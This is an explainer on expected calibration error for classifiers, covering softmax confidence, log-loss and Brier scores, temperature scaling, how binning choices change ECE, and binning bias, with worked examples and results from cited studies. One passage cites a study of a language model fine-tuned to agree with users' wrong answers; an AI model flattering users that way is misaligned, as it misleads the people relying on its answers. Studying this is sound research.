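# Expected calibration error: how it is estimated, how it is biased, and whether to tune models by it or by log-loss

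## Calibration, log-loss and temperature scaling

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how closely a classifier's probabilities match the rate at which its predictions are right. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers also attach a probability to the class they pick, and people act on it. A hospital, for example, can send scans with low probabilities to a physician and let the rest through without review. This is safe only if predictions with high probabilities are rarely wrong.

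Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of its predictions on 1,000 different inputs. About 800 of those predictions should be right. If only 650 are, the classifier is overconfident at that level, and if 900 are, it is underconfident. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the Met Office, Britain's weather service, which used to explain on its website that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but that over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

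### Confidence and calibration

A neural network that chooses among K classes ends in K real numbers, z₁ to z_K, one score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

With three classes and logits of 3, 1.4 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.09, 4.06 and 1. Dividing each by their total, about 25.14, gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.80. Softmax produces positive numbers that sum to one from any logits, but they need not match the true distribution of the classes, as Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*.

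A classifier is calibrated when confidence and accuracy agree at every level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as P(correct given confidence c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1. The probability here runs over the whole population of inputs the classifier might meet, of which any data set is only a sample. The true calibration error is the average size of the departure from this condition:

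true calibration error = E|P(correct given confidence c) − c|

The E stands for an average over the confidences the classifier produces, weighted by how often each occurs. If a classifier gives confidence 0.9 to half its inputs and is right on 80% of them, and gives 0.6 to the other half and is right on 65%, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the true calibration error is 0.075. Because the formula takes absolute values, the underconfidence in the second half does not offset the overconfidence in the first. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, mostly use the square root of the average squared gap. This gives large gaps more weight, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

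Nobody can compute the true calibration error directly from a data set, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images in a sample of 10,000 will share exactly the same value. The accuracy at confidence 0.8137 would have to come from a single image, which the classifier got either right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues note that estimating the true error is impossible without assumptions about how smoothly accuracy changes with confidence, and that nobody can verify those assumptions in practice. The standard approach, ECE, sorts predictions of similar confidence into bins and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. Many papers use "ECE" for both the population quantity and the estimate, which is unfortunate because the estimate can be too high or too low.

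A calibrated classifier can be useless. If half the pictures in a collection are of dogs and half are of cats, a classifier that gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being a dog has a true calibration error of zero but doesn't help distinguish dogs from cats.

### The top prediction and the other classes

The true calibration error depends only on the largest probability in each prediction. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example in which this is not enough. A diagnostic system assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of a long list of other conditions. Of 100 patients given these same probabilities, 50 turn out to have the benign tumour, 30 the aggressive cancer and 20 something else. Confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the calibration error is zero, even though the system gave the aggressive cancer a 10%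 chance and 30% of the patients had it.

Silva Filho and colleagues therefore separate three requirements. Confidence calibration concerns only the highest predicted probability. Classwise calibration requires that, for each class, a fraction s of the inputs given probability s for that class belong to it. Multiclass calibration, the most demanding, requires that among inputs given the same full list of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. Classwise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration. Their survey includes a constructed set of 40 cases in which every class is calibrated on its own, but the 20 cases with confidence 0.4 have an accuracy of only 0.35.

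The term "top-label calibration" is used in two senses. Kumar and colleagues call the error in the top probability "top-label calibration error", but *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) reserves "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, in which confidence must match accuracy separately for each predicted class. Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" and "dog" equally often, always with confidence 0.8, and is right on 90% of its "cat" predictions and 70% of its "dog" predictions. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it meets the looser condition but not the stricter one.

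Standard ECE estimates the error in the classifier's highest predicted probability. This is enough for deciding which scans a physician should see, but not when the severity of a mistake depends on which class the classifier missed.

### Log-loss and the Brier score

Two older measures use the whole list of probabilities and need no bins, because they score each prediction separately and then average the scores. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. For the prediction 0.80, 0.16, 0.04, it is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22, if the first class is true, about 1.8 if the second is true, and about 3.2 if the third is true. Log-loss has no upper limit. A probability of zero for the true class gives an infinite loss, and a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Papers on neural networks also call log-loss "negative log-likelihood"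 or "cross-entropy", and networks are usually trained to minimise it.

The Brier score is the sum, over the classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the first class is true, the same prediction scores (0.80 − 1)² + 0.16² + 0.04², or about 0.07. If the second is true, it scores about 1.3. The worst possible score is 2. Many later authors halve the score so that it runs from 0 to 1, so Brier scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

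On a single example, log-loss depends only on the probability given to the true class. If the first class is true, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same score. Silva Filho and colleagues explain why this does no harm on average. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The second class occurs one time in five, and then the second forecast has the higher loss, so its expected log-loss is 0.64, against 0.50 for the first. Log-loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Neither measures calibration alone, since both also reward a classifier for telling the classes apart.

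### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies is a practice that comes from meteorology. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table, reprinted by Silva Filho and colleagues, that grouped 123 rain forecasts in steps of ten percentage points. Fifteen forecasts put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%. ECE calculations also group predictions by stated probability and compare each group with the observed frequency.

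In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed his score to address a different concern, that forecasters would tailor their statements to whatever system scored them. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Stating a 30% chance every time, the best a forecaster could do without telling one day from another, would have scored 0.42. Brier also compared 85 forecasts with the observed frequency of rain and concluded that the forecaster's probabilities carried information but that the scale needed adjusting.

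Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported from programmes in the United States that weather forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, define a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions can be "accepted at face value". They observe that someone who states the long-run frequency of rain every day meets this definition but is useless. Good calibrated forecasters differ from poor ones in refinement, which is roughly how far their probabilities spread towards 0 and 1. DeGroot and Fienberg also showed that any proper score splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, and much of the argument over ECE and log-loss depends on this result.

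Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%, while LeNet's was 4.9%.

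That finding does not hold for every network built since. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises work by Minderer and colleagues showing that *vision transformers*, a newer design for images, tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks such as ResNet on data like their training data. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) found both a vision transformer and a 50-layer ResNet mildly underconfident on brain scans. For language models, Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, cite evidence that calibration is fairly good after the first phase of training but gets worse with later reinforcement learning and with step-by-step reasoning. Users therefore have to measure whether a given classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

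### Temperature scaling

The repair that Guo and colleagues recommended uses a single number. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

At T = 1 nothing changes. A larger T pulls the probabilities together, towards 1/K each, and a T below 1 pushes them apart, towards certainty in the top class. Dividing by a positive number leaves the order of the logits alone, so the predicted class stays the same and so does the accuracy. For the logits 3, 1.4 and 0, calculated before rounding:

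| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.27, 0.13 |
| Log-loss if the first class is true | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Log-loss if the second class is true | 1.82 | 1.31 |
| Brier score if the first class is true | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Brier score if the second class is true | 1.34 | 0.91 |

Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives the same result without the logits. For T = 2, the square roots are 0.894, 0.4 and 0.2, and dividing them by their sum, 1.494, gives 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13 again.

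The higher temperature raises the log-loss when the prediction is right and lowers it when the prediction is wrong. If 100 inputs all have these logits and the three classes occur 60, 27 and 13 times, the average log-loss is 1.05 at T = 1 and 0.93 at T = 2, and the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.20 to zero. If the classes instead occur 80, 16 and 4 times, the probabilities at T = 1 are already correct, and moving to T = 2 would raise the average log-loss from 0.60 to 0.70.

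Temperature scaling works surprisingly well on real networks for such a simple method. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%. The models in the brain-scan study were underconfident, which requires a temperature below 1. The fitted temperature averaged 0.62, and ECE fell from about 0.066 to 0.020 for the transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the ResNet. Mattei and Loureiro trace the technique to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated, though Guo and colleagues knew of no use of it for calibration before their own. The "temperature" setting that makes a language model's text more or less varied uses the same formula, but users usually set it by hand, without labelled data.

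### Choosing a setting on the validation set

Calibrating a classifier requires finding T from labeled data, and the choice of data matters. Researchers ordinarily divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, often millions of them. They use the validation set to choose settings such as T, and the test set only for the final measurement. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

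The training set is poorly suited to fitting a temperature. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training log-loss further by becoming more confident, and that confidence appears justified on those examples. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the classifier gets every example right, log-loss keeps falling as the temperature T shrinks towards zero. This can also happen on a validation set too small to contain a mistake. Fitting the temperature on the test set would avoid this, but the test results would then make the chosen temperature look better than it is.

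The temperature can be chosen by minimising either log-loss or ECE on the validation set. In the example of 100 identical inputs, log-loss and calibration error were lowest at the same temperature. A real validation set contains thousands of different logit vectors, and no single T can correct them all. ECE and log-loss weigh the remaining errors differently, so they can select different temperatures, and the same applies to other settings, such as how long to train. Guo and colleagues fitted T by log-loss and then reported ECE. Mattei and Loureiro defend log-loss because it is a proper score and easy to minimise, with a single minimum if the validation set contains at least one misclassified input. Penso cites earlier work for the opposing view that minimising ECE directly gives better calibration. But Penso's own experiments use a version of ECE both to calibrate and to evaluate, which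 favours a temperature chosen to make ECE small. Whether the true calibration error also falls depends on how well ECE estimates it.

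## How ECE is computed from bins

Computing ECE requires the classifier's confidence in its prediction for each of n test examples, and a 1 if the prediction was right or a 0 if it was wrong.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, the bins.
2. Put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the accuracy (the share of predictions that were right) and the mean confidence.
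4. Take the absolute difference between the two. This is the bin's gap.
5. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions.

As a formula:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

The sum runs over the M bins. Bin m holds n_m predictions, with accuracy acc_m and mean confidence conf_m. Empty bins have no weight.

Multiplying a bin's accuracy by the number of predictions in it gives the number of correct answers. Multiplying its mean confidence by the same count gives the number of correct answers expected if the confidences were calibrated. ECE sums the absolute differences between these two numbers over all bins and divides by n, the total number of predictions.

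Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht named the measure in 2015, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) say in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the 2015 definition left open how to draw the bins and how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues used equal-width bins, counted only the probability of the predicted class, and set M to 15 in their main table of results. Many later papers copied all three choices. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, on tracing engineered DNA to the laboratory that designed it, makes the same choices, including the 15 bins. The *Calibration Error* function in the TorchMetrics software library also uses 15 equal-width bins by default. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that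 authors rarely justify their binning.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets seven of them right:

| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With ten equal-width bins, the five bins below 0.5 are empty and the other five give:

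| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 0.565 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 1 | 0.650 | 1.00 | 0.350 | 0.035 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 1 | 0.850 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 4 | 0.953 | 0.75 | 0.203 | 0.081 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.194.

With five equal-width bins, only three contain predictions. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 has a gap of 0.065, the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 a gap of 0.050, and the bin from 0.8 to 1.0 a gap of 0.132. Weighted by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, these gaps give an ECE of 0.094. A single bin gives the same result, because the mean confidence is 0.794 and the accuracy is 0.7. The two results agree because the classifier is overconfident in all three of the wider bins, so no gaps cancel when they are merged. Using ten bins separates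 out two in which the classifier was underconfident.

Narrower bins raise the ECE further. Fifteen equal-width bins give 0.256, and bins narrow enough to separate every prediction give 0.360. So the same ten predictions can have an ECE of 9% or 36%, depending on the bins. Ten predictions are far too few to judge a classifier. The choice of bins usually matters much less on test sets of thousands, but it still affects the result.

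### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. In Guo and colleagues' version, each bin has a bar whose height is its accuracy, and a diagonal line marks where the bars would end if accuracy matched confidence. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and one that rises above it indicates underconfidence. In the ten-bin example, the bars for 0.6–0.7 and 0.8–0.9 reach 1.0, and the other three end below the diagonal.

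The diagram shows the direction of each gap, which ECE discards by taking absolute values, so an ECE of 0.05 can come from an overconfident or an underconfident model. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, recommend checking the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, because its sign shows whether to raise or lower the temperature.

The diagram usually doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so Guo and colleagues warn that readers can't tell from it what share of the predictions is calibrated. In the example, the bar for 0.6–0.7 has the largest gap and looks as reliable as the others, but it is based on a single prediction. A histogram of the confidences, printed above or below the diagram, shows the missing counts.

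The distance from a bar to the diagonal also only approximates the gap in the formula. In the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, a bar showing an accuracy of 0.8 is 0.10 below the diagonal at the bin's centre, 0.9. ECE uses the bin's mean confidence, 0.932, which gives a gap of 0.132.

### The number of bins

There is no generally accepted value for the number of bins, M. In wide bins, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out, which lowers ECE. Narrow bins hold few predictions, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise it.

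ECE also groups predictions more coarsely than the number of bins implies. With K classes, confidence (the largest predicted probability) is at least 1/K. On a two-class problem it is therefore at least 0.5, and only eight of 15 equal-width bins can hold a prediction. Neural networks tend to be confident, which narrows the range further. Nixon and colleagues observe that with 10 to 20 bins, one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE.

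Some authors set the number of bins based on the sample size. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) uses Sturges' rule, a histogram formula that adds one to the base-2 logarithm of the sample size and rounds up. This gives 11 bins for the paper's 1,000 test questions and would give 15 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100. The rule doesn't take calibration into account, but a fixed rule prevents researchers from choosing the number of bins after seeing the results.

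Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of recalibration methods can change considerably with the number of bins. They applied several methods to one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then ranked the methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, using many variants of ECE, and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The average correlation was 0.59 for variants with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for variants with equal-width bins, which most papers use.

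### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-mass binning sorts the predictions by confidence and cuts the list into M groups of equal size. Every bin has the same weight, so ECE is the plain average of the gaps. Five equal-mass bins divide the ten example predictions into pairs with gaps of 0.065, 0.185, 0.185, 0.075 and 0.480. The resulting ECE is 0.198, more than twice the 0.094 from five equal-width bins.

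Equal-mass bins are narrower where predictions are concentrated, and none are empty or nearly empty. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, uses 15 equal-mass bins because cancerous and healthy samples were not equally common in its data, and equal-width bins would have left some high-confidence bins empty.

Equal-mass bins can be too wide where predictions are scarce. Nixon and colleagues, who recommend these bins, acknowledge that one may have to span a very wide range to include enough predictions. If few predictions have a confidence below 0.8, the lowest bin could combine a prediction at 0.35 with one at 0.79, and its average would not describe either prediction well.

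### Confidence that clusters on a few values

Both kinds of bin assume that confidence varies more or less continuously, which is reasonable for softmax probabilities but not for a language model that states its confidence in words. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions and rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated its confidence 95 on 41% of the questions, and its three most common values made up 83% of its ratings.

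Bin edges matter a great deal with data like these, because 41% of the answers have a confidence of 95 and twenty equal-width bins have an edge at exactly 0.95. If each bin includes its upper edge, as in Guo and colleagues' definition, these answers share a bin with those from 91 to 94. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, they share one with those from 96 to 99. Papers seldom mention which convention they use. With ten equal-mass bins, each should hold 10% of the answers, but because 41% have the same confidence, the program must either split identical values arbitrarily or make some bins larger than others.

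Dai and Wang recomputed ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU with different numbers of bins. In their text, they report a relative change of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table shows a larger one, from 0.082 to 0.102, or 24%. For Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick, the table shows a rise from 0.115 to 0.145, or 26%.

The type of bin made a bigger difference. With ten equal-mass bins, the ECE of GPT-5.2 was 0.051 instead of 0.082. This affects one of the paper's own findings, that models are better calibrated when they rate their confidence from 0 to 20:

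| Model and confidence scale | Ten equal-width bins | Ten equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The shorter 0–20 scale lowers ECE by about 0.03 for both models with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with equal-mass bins, which is little reason to change the scale. Dai and Wang also support the 0–20 scale with a measure that doesn't use these bins and shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

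### Which probabilities go into the bins

Standard ECE bins one probability per input, the largest. Class-wise ECE bins all of them. For each class k, it takes the probability that the classifier gave to k on every input, whether or not it predicted k. It sorts these probabilities into bins, compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of inputs that really belong to k, and averages the results over the K classes:

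class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_m (n_mk / n) × |freq_mk − prob_mk|

Here n_mk is the number of inputs whose probability for class k falls in bin m, freq_mk is the share of them that belong to k, and prob_mk is their mean probability for k. Nixon and colleagues call this version "static calibration error".

Class-wise ECE values look much smaller than standard ones and are not comparable with them. The gap between a bin's observed frequency and its mean predicted probability cannot exceed their sum. Weighted by bin size and added over all bins and classes, the frequencies total 1 and so do the probabilities, so the gaps total at most 2. Averaging over K classes therefore limits class-wise ECE to 2/K, or 0.02 with 100 classes. With that many classes, most predicted probabilities are close to zero and carry little information, so Nixon and colleagues also tried variants that ignore probabilities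 below 0.01.

A third option is to keep only the largest probability but bin the predictions separately for each predicted class, then average over the classes. This measures "top-label calibration" in the stricter sense.

Nixon and colleagues found that this change can reverse a verdict. They tested histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each confidence with the validation accuracy of its bin, and a version that does this separately for each class. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the errors were:

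| | Standard ECE | ECE separated by predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Histogram binning | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Histogram binning for each class | 0.083 | 0.156 |

Recalibrating each class separately gave a worse standard ECE than leaving the network alone, but the best of the three results on the separated version. Nixon and colleagues explain that a recalibration method looks good on a measure built on the same assumptions as the method itself. Chance probably inflates the right-hand column, because 1,000 classes leave few test images for each. But the standard ECE of 0.015 is clearly too favourable for someone who needs the confidences to hold class by class.

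ECE also depends on whether different types of question are pooled. Khan and Misri evaluated Laya, a model that picks from a list of options supplied by the user, on 1,065 test items. Its ECE was 0.073 over all items together, but 0.143 when they computed ECE separately for four types of question and averaged the results. The model was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 0.05 on multiple-choice questions with three to five options.

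For a two-class problem, a program can bin either the confidence in the predicted class or the probability of the positive class, such as "cancer", which can range from 0 to 1. TorchMetrics describes its two-class function as "top-label", but its example matches the second method. The example uses two bins and positive-class probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, and only the last three cases are positive. Both methods give an ECE of 0.29 when it is computed from absolute gaps, but only binning the positive-class probabilities gives the maximum gap of 0.3167 that the documentation reports.

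### Absolute, squared or maximum gap

The last choice is how to combine the gaps. The squared version takes the weighted average of the squared gaps and then the square root. The maximum version, which Guo and colleagues also credit to Naeini and his co-authors, reports only the largest gap and goes by the name of maximum calibration error (MCE). For the ten example predictions:

| Bins | Absolute | Squared | Maximum |
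|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Five equal-width | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.132 |
| Ten equal-width | 0.194 | 0.210 | 0.350 |
| Five equal-mass | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.480 |

For any set of bins, the squared figure is at least as large as the absolute one, and the maximum is at least as large as the squared one. Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. But the worst bin is often the one with the least data. With ten equal-width bins, the maximum of 0.350 comes from a single correct prediction made with a confidence of 0.65, which is not evidence of miscalibration.

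Nixon and colleagues recommend squared gaps, but their results are mixed and give only a weak basis for preferring either squared or absolute gaps. Variants with squared gaps agreed with each other more closely than variants with absolute gaps about which CIFAR-10 networks were best calibrated (a rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.43). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they agreed less closely (0.19 against 0.35). Rankings with squared gaps were also more sensitive to the number of bins.

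One can also drop the weights, so that a bin with ten predictions counts as much as a bin with ten thousand. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, report this unweighted average next to ECE. Segmentation means assigning a class to every point of an image, for example marking which parts of a brain scan are tumour. On their brain scans, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.340 to 0.005 but raised the unweighted average from 0.087 to 0.146. The weights may not explain the whole difference, since Kirscher and colleagues computed ECE separately for each image with 50 bins, but computed the unweighted average over all images at once with 15 bins. They call the unweighted average "average calibration error" (ACE), but in Nixon and colleagues' paper ACE stands for "adaptive calibration error", a class-wise measure with equal-mass bins.

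### When the choice changes a conclusion

Changing the bins nearly always changes the ECE. It can also change the ranking of methods, depending on how far apart they are and how much the new version of ECE differs from the old one. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on one CIFAR-10 network by 32 variants of ECE. Temperature scaling came first under the standard version, third when they binned each predicted class separately, and fifth when the only change was from equal-width to equal-mass bins. It stayed first when they squared the gaps. Their table gives the methods' ranks but not their scores, so some of the methods that changed places may have been almost tied. Even so, whether temperature scaling ranked first on this network depended on the choice of bins.

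More recent checks found stable rankings. Khan and Misri compared Laya's original confidences with two recalibrated versions, one from temperature scaling and one from isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. They fitted both separately for each type of question and averaged the ECE over the types:

| Bins | Original | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
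|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The order is the same in every row. The improvement over the original confidences is reliable, but temperature scaling's lead over isotonic regression is not, because it depends more on the random division of the data than on the bins. When Khan and Misri repeated the ten-bin calculation with ten different random divisions into fitting and test portions, isotonic regression averaged 0.074 and temperature scaling 0.078.

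Kirscher and colleagues recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for a selection of their methods on three segmentation data sets. Most values changed little, and the ranking of methods stayed stable. The unweighted average over bins changed more, because adding bins leaves more of them sparsely filled, and these get the same weight as the others. Segmentation is probably an easy case for ECE, since every image provides a huge number of points and even narrow bins are well filled. They did not test the more common choices of 10 and 15 bins.

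Models can keep the same order by ECE when the number of bins changes, even if the differences between them are due to chance. Sahoo compared three versions of a language model, one of them trained to agree with users' wrong answers, and found ECEs of 0.097, 0.099 and 0.103. Their order was the same with 11, 15 and 32 bins. But the 95% interval for each value was about 0.05 wide, and a difference as large as that between the highest and lowest would arise by chance 38% of the time. All the calculations used the same 1,000 questions, so a chance advantage for one version could persist under every binning.

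Comparing ECE between papers is riskier than comparing it within one, because the papers may use different bins. In Dai and Wang's results, GPT-5.2 had a lower ECE on the 0–50 scale than on the 0–100 scale with 10, 15 or 20 bins. But its ECE was 0.085 on the 0–50 scale with 20 bins and 0.082 on the 0–100 scale with 10. If one team had reported only the first figure and another only the second, comparing them would have made the 0–100 scale look better. The number of bins can also determine whether a model meets a fixed limit. If a company required an ECE below 0.09 before using a model, GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale would pass with 10 equal-width bins and fail with 15.

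## Why averaging within bins hides miscalibration

Some of ECE's dependence on bins would remain even with unlimited data. For any fixed set of bins, ECE would converge to a single value, the binned error. But positive and negative gaps between confidence and accuracy in the same bin would still cancel, so the binned error can be lower than the true calibration error, a shortfall called binning bias.

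Suppose a classifier gives half its inputs a confidence of 0.82 and is right on 92% of them. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.98 and is right on 88%. The gap is 0.10 in both halves, in opposite directions, so the true calibration error is 0.10. The binned error depends on whether the halves share a bin:

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
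| 0.8–0.9 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The binned error is 0 with one bin and 0.10 with two. More data would not change either result. A hospital that relied on the single bin and skipped review for predictions above 0.95 would expect 2% of them to be wrong, but 12% are.

### The binned error never exceeds the true error

Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can lower the error but never raise it. Write C for the confidence and r(C) for the signed gap, P(correct given C) − C. The true calibration error is the average of |r(C)|. Within a bin B, accuracy minus mean confidence is the average of r(C) over that bin. Jensen's inequality, applied to the absolute value, states that the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values:

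|E[r(C) given C in B]| ≤ E[|r(C)| given C in B]

Multiplying both sides by the bin's share of the predictions and adding up the bins gives the binned error on the left and the true error on the right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the proof in this form, and Kumar and colleagues' version also covers squared gaps.

The two sides are equal if r(C) never changes sign within a bin. A classifier that is overconfident at every confidence level therefore has the same binned error with one bin as with a hundred. With squared gaps, binning lowers the measured error whenever the gap varies within a bin. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a gap of 0.02 and the other half have a gap of 0.10 in the same direction. The mean absolute gap is 0.06 with or without binning, but binning reduces the root-mean-square gap from 0.072 to 0.06.

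With a single bin, the binned error is the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence, so this difference is a lower limit on the true error. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) derive the same limit by treating wrong and right predictions separately. They multiply the average confidence on wrong predictions by the error rate, multiply the average of one minus confidence on right predictions by the accuracy, and subtract the second product from the first.

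A bin can also hide a large local gap without any cancellation. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found a gap of only 0.0215 in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. But accuracy was 50% for confidences between 0.90 and 0.91, and below 73% for those between 0.90 and 0.96. The bin's average gap was small because most of its predictions had a confidence above 0.98, where the gap was small. Splitting this bin would greatly increase the maximum gap, but would raise ECE only if the network were underconfident elsewhere in the bin.

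### More bins usually help, but not always

By the same proof, dividing each bin into smaller ones never lowers the binned error or raises it above the true error. Going from 5 equal-width bins to 10 and then 20 divides the existing bins, but going from 10 to 15 moves the edges, so the binned error can fall.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an extreme two-class example adapted from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). The classifier gives the positive class a probability just below 0.5 on inputs that never belong to it, and just above 0.5 on inputs that always do, so the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency is almost 0.5 for both groups. With an odd number of equal-width bins, all the inputs fall in the middle bin and the gaps cancel, while an even number puts a bin edge at 0.5, which separates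 the groups. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 examples, ECE jumped back and forth between about 0 and about 0.5 as the number of bins increased from 1 to 100. Binning by confidence in the predicted class would avoid the problem here, because this classifier is always right and its confidence is always close to 0.5.

### A construction that defeats any fixed bins

Kumar and colleagues also show that the bias can be almost 0.5 for any choice of bins. Suppose a classifier's confidences are uniform between 0.49 and 0.51, and one bin covers 0.49 to 0.50, so its mean confidence is 0.495. If the classifier is right on every input in the lowest 49.5% of that bin and wrong on the rest, the bin's accuracy is also 0.495 and the gap is zero. The binned error is zero if every bin is arranged this way, with the share of correct inputs equal to the bin's mean confidence. But at each individual confidence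 the accuracy is either 0 or 1, which is at least 0.49 away from the confidence, so the true error is at least 0.49.

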